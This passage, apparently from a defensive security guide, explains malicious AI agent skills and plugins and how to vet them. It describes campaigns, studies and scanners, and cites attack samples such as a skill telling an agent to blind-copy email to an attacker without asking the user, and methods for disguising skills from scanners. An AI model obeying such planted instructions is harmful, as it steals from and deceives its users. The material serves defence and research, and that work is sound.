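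By then the counters on skills.sh had passed 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats Zenity Labs' warning that these are not unique users. Each skill's counter stood near 300,000, and the skills came from one repository, so people may often have installed the whole family at once and added to every counter. There could then have been closer to 300,000 separate installations, and fewer people still, since one person or automated build system can install the same skill repeatedly. Some of the installs also date from before 11 July. The malware ran only if an agent opened and followed the guide, or if someone installed or used the attacker's copy of Paperclip. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials.

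### DeepSeek-Claw

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the institutions of the European Union, included a notice about a deceptive OpenClaw skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" in its *Cyber Brief (May 2026)* (2026). The notice is not official confirmation, because CERT-EU states in a footnote that the brief's conclusions reflect public sources and not its own position. The evidence comes from *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader*, an analysis of the skill by Wani (2026) at the US security company Zscaler.

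DeepSeek-Claw was disguised as a way to connect OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models. Its SKILL.md contained two sets of installation instructions. On Windows, a single command silently installed Remcos, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, records what the user types and steals the browser cookies that keep them logged in. The attackers had a genuine, digitally signed copy of the meeting software GoToMeeting load their code to avoid detection. The other instructions, for Mac, Linux and manual installation, led to GhostLoader, which displayed a fake password prompt and then collected login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and credentials for cloud services.

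In both cases, a person or an agent could carry out the steps. An agent with permission to run commands might treat them as routine setup, in which case nobody would have to be fooled into pasting anything. Wani does not report how many people or agents installed the skill.

Nothing in Wani's analysis connects the skill to DeepSeek itself. He lists 13 similar GitHub repositories, some named after other products, including Claude, from Anthropic, and Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. Buyers who choose or avoid components by country can't tell from such a name who really wrote the skill.

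### How users come to choose a malicious skill

The attackers in all these cases relied on imitation. Koi found 29 skills with variations on ClawHub's name, including clawhubb and cllawhub, which could catch anyone who mistyped the name of the official installation tool. Removing one listing achieves little if another is ready to replace it. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake "clawhub" tool that disappeared from the marketplace on 3 February, while a variant named clawdhub1 stayed up and had nearly 100 installs. Many of the ClawHavoc skills had names that differed only in five random characters at the end, which suggests that the attackers generated them automatically.

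Rankings can make a malicious skill look popular. On 11 July, the day the six Paperclip copies became harmful, they were number 8 on the skills.sh list of trending skills, with 46,600 installs in total. If a marketplace's counter doesn't distinguish users, an attacker can reach such a list either by offering something useful until enough people install it or by using a program to install the skill repeatedly. Zenity Labs does not claim that this attacker faked any installs. However, one of the skills already had 2,264 installs when it first appeared in the marketplace's records, three days after the attacker created the copy, which is a lot for an unknown account to attract so quickly.

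Malicious skills also spread between sites without the attacker doing anything. Several marketplaces search public GitHub repositories and list whatever skills they find, so one malicious repository can appear on all of them. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (February 2026)* (2026) notes that the ClawHavoc skills appeared on both ClawHub and GitHub. Finding the same skill on three marketplaces is therefore not evidence that three organisations have checked it. A skill that one marketplace has removed may also still be available elsewhere. Zenity Labs warns that copies of the harmful Paperclip instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines.

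### The test of eleven MCP marketplaces

Tool servers have their own marketplaces. In 2026 the Israeli company OX Security tried to publish a malicious entry on 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. The company says in *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, its summary for security managers, that they did so "with no review".

The test shows how easily someone can get a tool server listed. It doesn't show that users would have installed it or that these registries already contained many malicious servers. The sample of eleven is also small, and OX Security sells protection against such attacks. Still, a registry that accepts one malicious entry without review has no obvious way to stop the next. For the manufacturer, a listing on such a site is evidence only that someone submitted the server, not that anyone checked it.

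### What malicious skills do

The most careful study so far of malicious skills is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a different team from the one that tested routers. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, both of which index GitHub. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They searched the scripts and written instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or text that tells the agent to ignore its user. A language model helped with the prose. This left 4,287 candidates.
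2. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment with fake credentials planted as bait, and recorded which files it opened and which outside addresses it contacted. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently compared what each of the 762 did with what its documentation described. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

Most of the skills rejected in the last step were legitimate tools whose behaviour looked alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences. The marketplaces later removed or delisted all 157 confirmed skills, which gives some outside support to the researchers' judgement.

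Of the 157 skills, 118 ran commands or fetched code from elsewhere, 107 targeted credentials, and 90 sent data out. A typical skill combined several of these. Of the 632 harmful features the researchers labelled, 84% were in the SKILL.md files and fewer than 9% were in scripts, so checking only the code would have missed most of them.

Liu and colleagues found two main strategies. In 110 skills, the attacker used downloaded code, usually to steal data, and did not try to override the agent's other instructions. In 16, the attacker overrode those instructions and downloaded nothing. Only eight skills did both. Skills that override instructions would be more dangerous to the purchasing assistant than their small share suggests, because its job is to read and write business messages. For example, one email skill told the agent to blind-copy messages to the attacker and added "do NOT ask user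 permission". Another skill, for the chat service Slack, forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions.

A few skills attacked users through the harness's settings, which plugins can also contain. One set up hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically before or after each tool call, and used them to send the results of the agent's work to an outside server. A hook runs regardless of the model's output, so a model's resistance to malicious instructions doesn't protect against it. Another skill redirected all requests for Claude models to the attacker's server, which answered with a different model. The user's requests would then pass through a malicious router that the user had never signed up for.

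The researchers found that 115 of the 157 skills (73%) had functions that users could not have inferred from the public description. The most common were connections to undocumented addresses, followed by actions that occurred only under certain conditions. One skill for making presentations was a copy of a legitimate 484-line skill, with three added lines that made the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to a stranger. In the other 42 skills, a careful reader could have inferred the harmful behaviour from the documentation.

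One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, so these percentages partly describe a single attacker, and a change in that publisher's methods could have altered most of the study's averages. The publisher made all 85 from the same template and presented each under the name of a different brand, in fields from finance to health care. Every one carried an assurance that users' credentials were "never transmitted" and then ran a script from a remote server.

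The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of common risks. Liu and colleagues used its list for agentic applications when choosing their patterns and grading the severity of each. That list includes supply-chain compromise, which covers ClawHavoc, and the hijacking of an agent's goals, which better describes the email skill. OWASP also has a separate list for skills. Security teams use the categories as a shared vocabulary, which helps a company compare reports from vendors that use different terms, but the categories do not show how often each kind of attack occurs.

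### How common malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues' 157 skills are 0.16% of those they collected, while Koi's first audit put the share at 12%. The security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in early 2026, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. Liu and colleagues also cite two studies that searched for risky patterns without confirming malicious intent. In one, the networking company Cisco flagged 10.7% of skills as critical. The other, an earlier academic study, flagged 26.1%.

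| Estimate | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour seen in a test and confirmed by two people | 0.16% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Skills judged malicious, nearly all from one campaign | 12% |
| Koi, update | More than 10,700 on ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | Skills judged malicious | About 8% |
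| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills in the first weeks after release | Skills with a malicious payload | About 17% |
| Cisco | Skills checked by its scanner | Critical warnings, malicious or not | 10.7% |
| Earlier academic study | Skills checked for risky patterns | Possible weaknesses, malicious or not | 26.1% |

The last two rows measure risky patterns, which a skill can contain because its author was careless or because its task requires them. These figures therefore should not appear in a headline about malware.

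Among the rest, ClawHavoc accounts for most of the gap. Without that campaign, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills in 2,857, or 0.2%, very close to Liu and colleagues' result. Leaving out the most prolific publisher in Liu and colleagues' data lowers their own figure to 0.07%. One group with automated uploads can therefore take a marketplace with weak controls from almost no malicious skills to more than one in ten within days. Both teams' original figures may have been right for the site and week each team measured.

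The 0.16% is also a minimum. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 413 candidates that had passed their behavioural test and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the total rises to about 235 skills, or 0.24%. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off within 60 seconds. Counting all of those as malicious would raise the estimate to about 4%, but this is a rough upper limit for the candidates, because a dormant trigger could be an ordinary feature that the test never used. The 94,000 skills that matched no pattern were never run, and some of them could also be malicious.

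ClawHub has since added automatic screening, but Unit 42 found five malicious skills available there between February and May. That number can't be converted into a rate, but it is far below the hundreds in February. The drop may mean that the mass uploads stopped or that the remaining attackers hide better.

None of these percentages gives a particular buyer's risk, because people don't install skills at random. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports more than a million skills on skills.sh. Six harmful Paperclip skills would be less than 0.001% of that total, yet for part of July they were among the first skills visitors to the trending page would have seen. If the manufacturer chose its invoice skill because it was near the top of a list, it chose from the part of the marketplace where attackers most want their skills to appear.

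## Checking a skill or plugin before installing it

Before installing a skill, a company can ask whether it needs the skill, who publishes it, what its instructions and scripts do, what it fetches from elsewhere, and what happens when an agent runs it. Asking in that order saves time, because the first two questions take minutes and can rule out a skill before anyone scans it. For a plugin, the company needs to check every skill inside it the same way and also read the plugin's settings, which can contain malicious hooks.

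### Need and publisher

An employee could probably write the two things the purchasing assistant needs, a way to extract text from PDFs and some rules about which fields to compare. Many published skills are no more complex. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and found that only 12% to 16% of those from skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub contained any script, compared with 44% on ClawHub. A company can read a skill that has no scripts, keep the useful ideas and write its own version, which may contain mistakes but will have a known author.

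If the company does need someone else's skill, it should follow the link from the publisher's own website, because searching a marketplace by name can lead to an imitation. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, are weak evidence about any one skill. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a test in which the security company AIR submitted a fake skill to a marketplace repository with around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill was then listed with the whole repository's star count. AIR advertised it on Instagram and, by its own account, reached 26,000 agents.

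Someone else can also take over a trusted name. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace listings that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads. A publisher's digital signature would help users notice a change of owner, but Snyk pointed out that ClawHub did not require one in early 2026.

### What the instructions and scripts do

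A reviewer should read every file in the skill and compare each action with the skill's stated purpose. An invoice skill has to open PDFs, but not login keys. The reviewer should read the raw text, because a formatted page does not display comments or invisible characters. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, covers this problem and refers to the service's analysis of 35,878 skills in a separate post from earlier that October.

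Reviewers also need to read a skill's files together. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for solving remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. A reviewer who opened only one of the three files could mistake the skill for ordinary technical support.

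Few companies have time to read every skill this closely, so many use scanners. The simplest scanners search the files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. They are fast and give the same result every time, and a reviewer can look up the rule behind each warning. But the rules don't account for why a skill does something, and an attacker can rewrite a command so that no rule matches it.

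Fixed rules also produce many false alarms. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a small consultancy ran NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, on its own skills using only the fixed rules. The scanner gave a "do not install" verdict to 15 of the 53, almost all of them official plugins from software vendors. One was a skill for writing hooks, which contains commands that a rule would treat as suspicious. This is one company's experience, but it shows why nobody should let such a scanner delete skills automatically.

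Another kind of scanner uses a language model to analyse what a skill does. VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash this way, starting from SKILL.md and including the scripts and other files it refers to. A model can recognise a harmful instruction in unfamiliar wording and connect evidence from several files. However, the attacker writes the text the model evaluates, and Wang and colleagues note that instructions embedded in a skill, or just a harmless-sounding description, can mislead these scanners.

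ClawHub adopted VirusTotal's service in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the marketplace approves skills that the service rates harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily. The Decoder warns that the service can't catch targeted prompt injection. ClawHub has since added other evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, presents a dataset of 67,453 skill versions that lists each final verdict beside results from VirusTotal, fixed rules and SkillSpector.

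A company may not want to send a plugin containing its own code or settings to an outside service to be checked. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small model on local hardware can do much of the checking if other software first collects the relevant evidence. The system took under 30 seconds per skill. Its accuracy was noticeably lower on malicious skills from real marketplaces than on two other test collections.

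### What the skill fetches

AIR's fake skill directed the agent to install a software kit by following documentation at an outside address, which AIR controlled and which was not the genuine Google site. The skill itself contained no malicious setup instructions. AIR tried scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the major marketplaces, but they all analysed only the files in the package and did not check the linked page.

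A reviewer therefore has to list every outside address in the skill, find out who owns each one and read what it returns. The owner can still change that content after the review, so the safest rule for the purchasing assistant is to reject any skill that fetches further instructions or programs while it runs. If the skill needs a library, the manufacturer can get it separately from a known source.

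SKILL.md is the most important file to check. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills in a March snapshot of ClawHub and found between 7 and 23 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in separate installation scripts. The harness doesn't run the installation scripts automatically, but it gives SKILL.md to the model every time the agent uses the skill. A check designed for ordinary software packages would miss most of these commands because it concentrates on the installer.

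### What the skill does when an agent runs it

The third kind of scanner runs the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, and records what happens. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the best evidence so far for this approach. It first tests how well existing scanners detect disguised malicious skills, then presents a sandbox scanner called SkillDetonate.

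The researchers took 1,613 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and disguised them in two ways without changing what they did. One method rewrote the suspicious parts in an equivalent form. The other packed the original skill where the scanner wouldn't see it and restored it only when an agent ran it. They then ran the disguised skills through eight scanners, some based on fixed rules and some on language models. For each scanner, they counted how many of the skills it had originally flagged now passed.

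More than 90% of the packed skills passed every scanner. Over 80% of the rewritten skills passed most of the fixed-rule scanners, and 96% passed Cisco's, which combines rules with a language model. The two scanners that relied most on a model were expensive to run, so their results come from a random sample of 100 skills. Ji and colleagues also disguised ordinary skills and found no measurable loss of usefulness in Codex or Claude Code, so an attacker could disguise a skill without breaking it.

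The researchers could read each scanner's rules and retest a skill until it passed. The scanners are open source, so an attacker could do the same, though a careless one would have less success.

SkillDetonate leaves the wording aside and looks for harmful effects:

1. An agent uses the skill inside an isolated Linux environment.
2. If anything tries to open a sensitive file, such as a login key, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the contents.
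3. It follows the marker through files, programs, network connections and the model's context, even if the skill encodes the data on the way.
4. If the skill writes new instructions for itself, SkillDetonate passes these to the agent too, so that a packed skill unpacks and runs.
5. It raises an alarm if marked data goes to an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

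Without the markers from step 3, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because many legitimate skills open a sensitive file or use the network. Detection of packed skills fell from 95% to 30% without step 4.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark. Ji and colleagues also tried it on 622 malicious skills collected from real marketplaces, where it caught 87% on average across the original and disguised forms. They compared it with Cisco's scanner and with an agent that they simply asked whether each skill was malicious:

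| Method | Original real skills caught | Rewritten | Packed | False alarms on harmless benchmark skills | Time per skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 21 seconds |
| Agent asked for its judgement | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 153 seconds |

Cisco's scanner did best on undisguised skills, and it was seven times faster. A company can sensibly use a scanner like this to reject the obvious cases and test only the rest in the sandbox.

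The 87% detection rate needs some care because it covers only 622 of the 703 skills in the collection. The researchers left out the 81 they could not run and verify in a Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all of those, its detection rate would have been about 77%. The collection is also lopsided, since two accounts published 81% of it.

In most of the misses, the agent in the sandbox read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so the test had no harmful behavior to detect. In others, the skill needed a live server, an account or a key that the sandbox lacked. An attacker can also write a skill that does nothing harmful when it detects a test. The manufacturer should run its sandbox tests with the same model and harness that the purchasing assistant uses, because an instruction that one model ignores may work on another.

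SkillDetonate's rules also cover files, programs and network addresses. A skill with instructions to enter a false bank account through the approved database tool would probably break none of these rules. To catch that, the manufacturer would have to connect a copy of the supplier database to the sandbox and check the records afterwards.

### How far scanners agree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills (31%). Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five. Rejecting every skill with at least one warning would therefore exclude nearly a third of the skills, while rejecting only those flagged by all five would exclude almost none. Across skills.sh and ClawHub, individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills.

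To find out how many warnings were false alarms, the researchers took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based one had flagged and compared each with the GitHub project around it. A command that deletes cloud servers looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for managing them. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this comparison, which cost about a cent per skill. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all harmless.

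This is good evidence that most warnings are false, but weaker evidence that the remaining skills are safe. The method largely assumes that the surrounding project is trustworthy. The attacker in the Paperclip campaign copied an entire genuine project, so those malicious skills might well have matched their surroundings. The comparison also left out ClawHub, where researchers have found most of the known malicious skills, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project.

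Scanners often disagree, and buyers don't know which one to believe. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They generated most of the malicious ones and kept only those whose attack worked in a sandbox. The best of the tools made for skills scored 88.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

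That average hides a large difference between types of attack. The strongest tool caught 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on malicious written instructions. Tools borrowed from other fields didn't make up for this weakness. Scanners for ordinary software packages focus on code and prompt-injection filters focus on prose, so both can miss an attack that depends on code and prose together. Some borrowed tools caught many attacks only because they flagged nearly everything. The worst raised 3,979 false alarms on the 4,000 harmless skills.

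Guo and colleagues also found that VirusTotal's detection rate changed by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills they tested it on. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full benchmark but at the top on the 703 real skills, most of which came from a single cryptocurrency theft campaign. A vendor that advertises a detection rate on "real malware" may be reporting mostly how well its product recognises one attacker. The manufacturer should ask for separate results on malicious instructions, which are the more likely threat to an assistant that handles business email.

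### What an alarm means

About half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, which is far more than on any marketplace. When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner will raise more false alarms than true ones. The share of alarms that are true is

(detection rate × share malicious) ÷ (detection rate × share malicious + false-alarm rate × share harmless).

Suppose a scanner matches SkillDetonate's figures, catching 87% of malicious skills and raising a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. The table shows its expected results on 100,000 skills if 0.16% are malicious, as in a broad survey of GitHub, and if 12% are, as on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign. These are the lowest and highest confirmed estimates.

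| Result | If 0.16% are malicious | If 12% are malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills caught | 139 | 10,440 |
| Malicious skills missed | 21 | 1,560 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 6.5% | 86% |
| Share of passed skills that are malicious | 0.02% | 1.8% |

With the same scanner, an alarm in a quiet month is probably false, while an alarm during a mass attack is probably true.

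For a marketplace at the lower rate, automatic bans would remove about 14 legitimate skills for every malicious one. Holding flagged skills for human review would be better, and the workload is manageable. If authors submit 500 skills a day, as they did on ClawHub in early February, a 2% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms to review each day, and the scans take about 21 hours of machine time. During an attack like ClawHavoc, the marketplace could reasonably block flagged skills first and hear appeals later.

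A single company can be stricter. If the manufacturer considers 50 skills in a year, it should expect about one false alarm. Rejecting a harmless skill does little damage when the manufacturer can choose another or write its own, whereas missing a malicious one could expose every password on the server. The manufacturer can therefore reject anything this scanner flags, even though most alarms are false at the lower rate. It can't do the same with a scanner that flags 40% of all skills.

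The 2% false-alarm rate is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless benchmark skills, which were 50 skills in three forms each. If the actual rate were 5%, fewer than 3% of the alarms in the first column would be correct.

A larger trial by Wang and colleagues produced a better result than the calculation suggests. Their scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces, and they confirmed by hand that 400 of those (65%) were malicious. The other 220 were false alarms, far fewer than the 7,500 or so expected from the scanner's 5% false-alarm rate on their own 200-skill benchmark. Benchmark skills may be harder to judge than typical ones, so a buyer should measure false alarms on skills like those it uses. The marketplaces had not yet confirmed the 400 when Wang and colleagues published.

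### Flawed skills by honest authors

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Suppose the invoice skill copies the supplier's name from a PDF into a command and runs that command without checking the name. Someone could then send an invoice with a command hidden in the supplier's name, and the skill would run it. A malware scanner may miss this flaw, and a sandbox test with ordinary invoices would not reveal it.

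Li and colleagues looked for such flaws in their ClawHub snapshot and published the results in November 2026. They screened all 48,682 skills automatically, then reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand, which took about two person-months. They confirmed 315 skills that could run text supplied by the agent as a command or as code. They tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. Other reviewers could arrive at a somewhat different count than 315, because the two researchers agreed less often on this type of flaw than on the others.

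Flaws in third-party libraries were far more common but mattered much less. Among the skills whose libraries the researchers could identify, 49.6% used a library version with a publicly known vulnerability. In most of these, the vulnerability was already public when the author released the skill. But text from the agent could reach the vulnerable part of the library in only 3.0% of the affected skills. A company with limited time should therefore check the skill's own scripts before working through library warnings. Updating the libraries is still worthwhile where it is easy.

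Li and colleagues also gave 200 flagged skills to a working agent, together with outside content containing a planted command. The agent ran the command in 48.5% of cases, but the command reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. In nearly all the other cases where the command ran, the agent's shell, the program that interprets typed commands, ran it before the skill started. Repairing the skill would not have prevented those attacks. The harness has to pass text to skills without letting a shell interpret it, so the manufacturer should ask its US harness vendor how the product does this.

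Honest developers also expose passwords and access keys. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, analysed 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP and found leaks in 520 (3.1%). Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The most common mistake was printing a key while checking that a program worked. In ordinary software, the key might appear only on the programmer's screen, but in the purchasing assistant it would also reach the model's context and the host in Singapore. A later prompt injection could contain an instruction to repeat it.

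Li and colleagues confirmed only 22 skills that print credentials, in a collection nearly three times as large. They counted a case only if a genuine secret reached the output, which ruled out about 95% of the cases their automatic screen had flagged. Chen and colleagues used a broader definition, which included keys written into a skill's files and deliberate theft. The two teams also studied different marketplaces. Some skills do print credentials, but the 3.1% does not measure the share of skills that will print a user's password.

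Deleting an exposed key from a skill doesn't make it safe. Chen and colleagues found that after authors removed keys from 107 original repositories, the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies. The owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one. Before installation, the manufacturer can check for the printing mistake by giving the invoice skill a fake database password and running it on a few invoices, including one that causes an error. It can then search everything the skill returns to the model for that password.

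## Making sure an approved component does not change

A review covers a component's files as they were on one day, but the purchasing assistant may load its invoice skill every working day for years. If the skill changes after the review, the agent is using a version nobody has reviewed. In a *delayed switch*, also called a rug pull, attackers make a component harmful only after it has passed a review or gained users. The copied Paperclip skills on skills.sh, for instance, were harmless for their first six days.

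An approved component can change when its publisher updates it, someone takes over the publisher's account, a stranger claims a name or repository the publisher has abandoned, or the component fetches outside content that changes. A defence against one of these may not stop another.

### An update from the publisher

In 2025, a tool server called postmark-mcp let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. It was available on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, but Postmark had not written it. The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released in September, added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an outside address. Koi, which discovered the line, reported that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

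A reviewer of an earlier version would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful change came later. The emails still reached their recipients, so users had no sign of the change. If the purchasing assistant had used this tool server, its author would have received every request for a quotation. Removing the package from npm stopped new installations but left the harmful version running wherever it was already installed.

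Plugins can change just as easily. Red Hat Developer (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins have no fixed version or hash unless someone adds them. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so a malicious change left there reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

### A stolen account

In early 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub project behind Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. According to Pillar Security, a mistake in the project's automated build settings exposed an access token that let the attacker act as the project. In under 45 minutes, the attacker changed the main code, deleted 97 past releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code. Its code was meant to use AI coding agents already on the victim's machine to collect and send out sensitive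 information. Aqua Security later confirmed this.

In July 2025, an outsider used a token with excessive permissions to alter the source code of the official VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The outsider added an instruction for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with the instruction in it, but said a syntax error had kept the instruction from running.

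Both extensions were genuine products of well-known companies. Following a link from the publisher's own website protects against imitations, but here it would have led to the malicious version.

### An abandoned name

When a GitHub user changes their username, GitHub redirects the old addresses of their repositories to the new ones. Somebody else can then register the old username and create a repository with the same name, and the old address will lead to the newcomer's files. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories with enough downloads, but the names of less popular repositories stay available.

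Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many skills were vulnerable to this. They registered the abandoned usernames and entered the old repository names to see whether GitHub would allow them, but did not create the repositories, so the redirects kept working. Five of the seven repositories they could have claimed supplied 77 skills on skills.sh, and the other two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory. They kept the usernames afterwards so that no attacker could take them.

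Seven is probably too low, since GitHub accounts have to be registered by hand and the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. But most of the skills had few users, and the median on skills.sh was 25 downloads. The study showed that an attack was possible but did not find one.

The risk depends on how a marketplace delivers its skills. The installation tools for skills.sh and SkillsDirectory download each skill from GitHub when a user asks for it, so they would deliver a newcomer's files under the old listing. ClawHub delivers its own stored copies, which is safer on this point, although it has had far more known malicious skills than the other two. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the others also deliver stored copies.

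### A link whose content changes

AIR's fake skill, which the scanners passed in June 2026, tested the remaining route. The skill, brand-landingpage, was advertised as a way to design a web page with Stitch, a real Google tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the copy on GitHub. It told the agent to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. An honest author might write the same instructions for a new product, but the links led to stitch-design.ai instead of Google's site, stitch.withgoogle.com.

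After the skill passed review, AIR replaced the content behind the link. The Next Web reported that the new content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

Outsiders can verify part of AIR's account. Hoppe found the request to add the skill to a popular collection, the maintainers' review and the SKILL.md file, which was still online in September. These records show that a real project accepted the skill and that the skill pointed to a lookalike site, but they can't show how many agents followed the link. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells security products for agents and presumably took the number from its server records.

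AIR never had to alter the SKILL.md file. A company that had kept an exact copy of the reviewed file and checked daily that it was unchanged would still have been exposed.

### What a hash proves and what a signature adds

SHA-256, a common way of calculating a file's hash, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, the result begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that two files are identical.

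*Pinning* uses a hash to fix a component to one reviewed version. The manufacturer records the hash of the invoice skill when it approves it and refuses to run any version with a different hash. As with the model's files, a matching hash doesn't show that the skill is safe. It also doesn't show who wrote it.

A publisher uses a secret key to create a *digital signature* for a file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the manufacturer already knows which public key belongs to the publisher, a valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key approved this exact file.

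Suppose that the publisher of the invoice skill signs each version, and that the manufacturer has recorded both the public key and the hash of the version it reviewed. The two checks would then give these results:

| What has happened | Does the hash match? | Is the signature valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has changed | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher has released an update, honest or malicious | No | Yes |
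| A thief with the publisher's password, but not the signing key, has uploaded a new version | No | No |
| A thief with the signing key has uploaded a new version | No | Yes |
| A stranger has claimed the publisher's old repository and replaced the skill | No | No |
| The skill is the same, but a page it links to has changed | Yes | Yes |

The hash detects every change to the files, including harmless ones, so a mismatch means only that somebody has to review the skill again. The signature helps decide whether the new version is worth reviewing, but it would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the same person published the good versions and the bad one. Neither check would have exposed AIR's swap, so the manufacturer still needs its rule against skills that fetch instructions or programs while they run.

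Marketplaces for agent components have been slow to adopt signing. Molecule AI, for example, lists it as a future feature of its agent platform. Authors would sign their tool definitions, and the platform would store a hash of each definition and reject later changes.

### Provenance records and private registries

A *provenance record* covers the step between source code and finished package. The system that builds the package signs a statement of which version of the source it used, how it built the package and the resulting hash. A buyer can then check that the package came from the public source code, which is easier to review than the package itself.

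Requiring a provenance record would help against some stolen accounts. LiteLLM's maintainers said early evidence pointed to attackers uploading the malicious versions of March 2026 directly to the Python registry, without going through the project's normal build process. A harness that required a valid record from that process would have rejected those uploads, because they could not have had one. But in the Amazon Q case, the outsider changed the source code and Amazon's own system built the release. A provenance record for that release would have been accurate, even though the extension contained the instruction to delete files.

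Users who keep their own copy of an approved component are protected if the original is changed or removed. The attacker who deleted Trivy's releases also deleted their published lists of hashes, so a user who had saved neither the releases nor the hashes would have lost the official way to check an old download. Components also disappear for ordinary reasons. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected skills in early 2026, 21,800 of the skills listed on marketplaces were no longer in the linked repositories.

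A company with more than a few components can put its copies in a *private registry*, an internal site that holds only approved versions, and set each harness to install only from there. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for software packages, with an internal server or a list of approved packages between the agent and the public registries. The private registry should store the files themselves, because a registry that stores links to GitHub has the same weakness as skills.sh.

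A private registry can be attacked too. Trent describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. The attacker stole a software company's GitHub credentials and poisoned a package published under the company's name. Only a few people, and no agent, should therefore be able to add or replace a component.

### How Plugin4Shell defeated pinning

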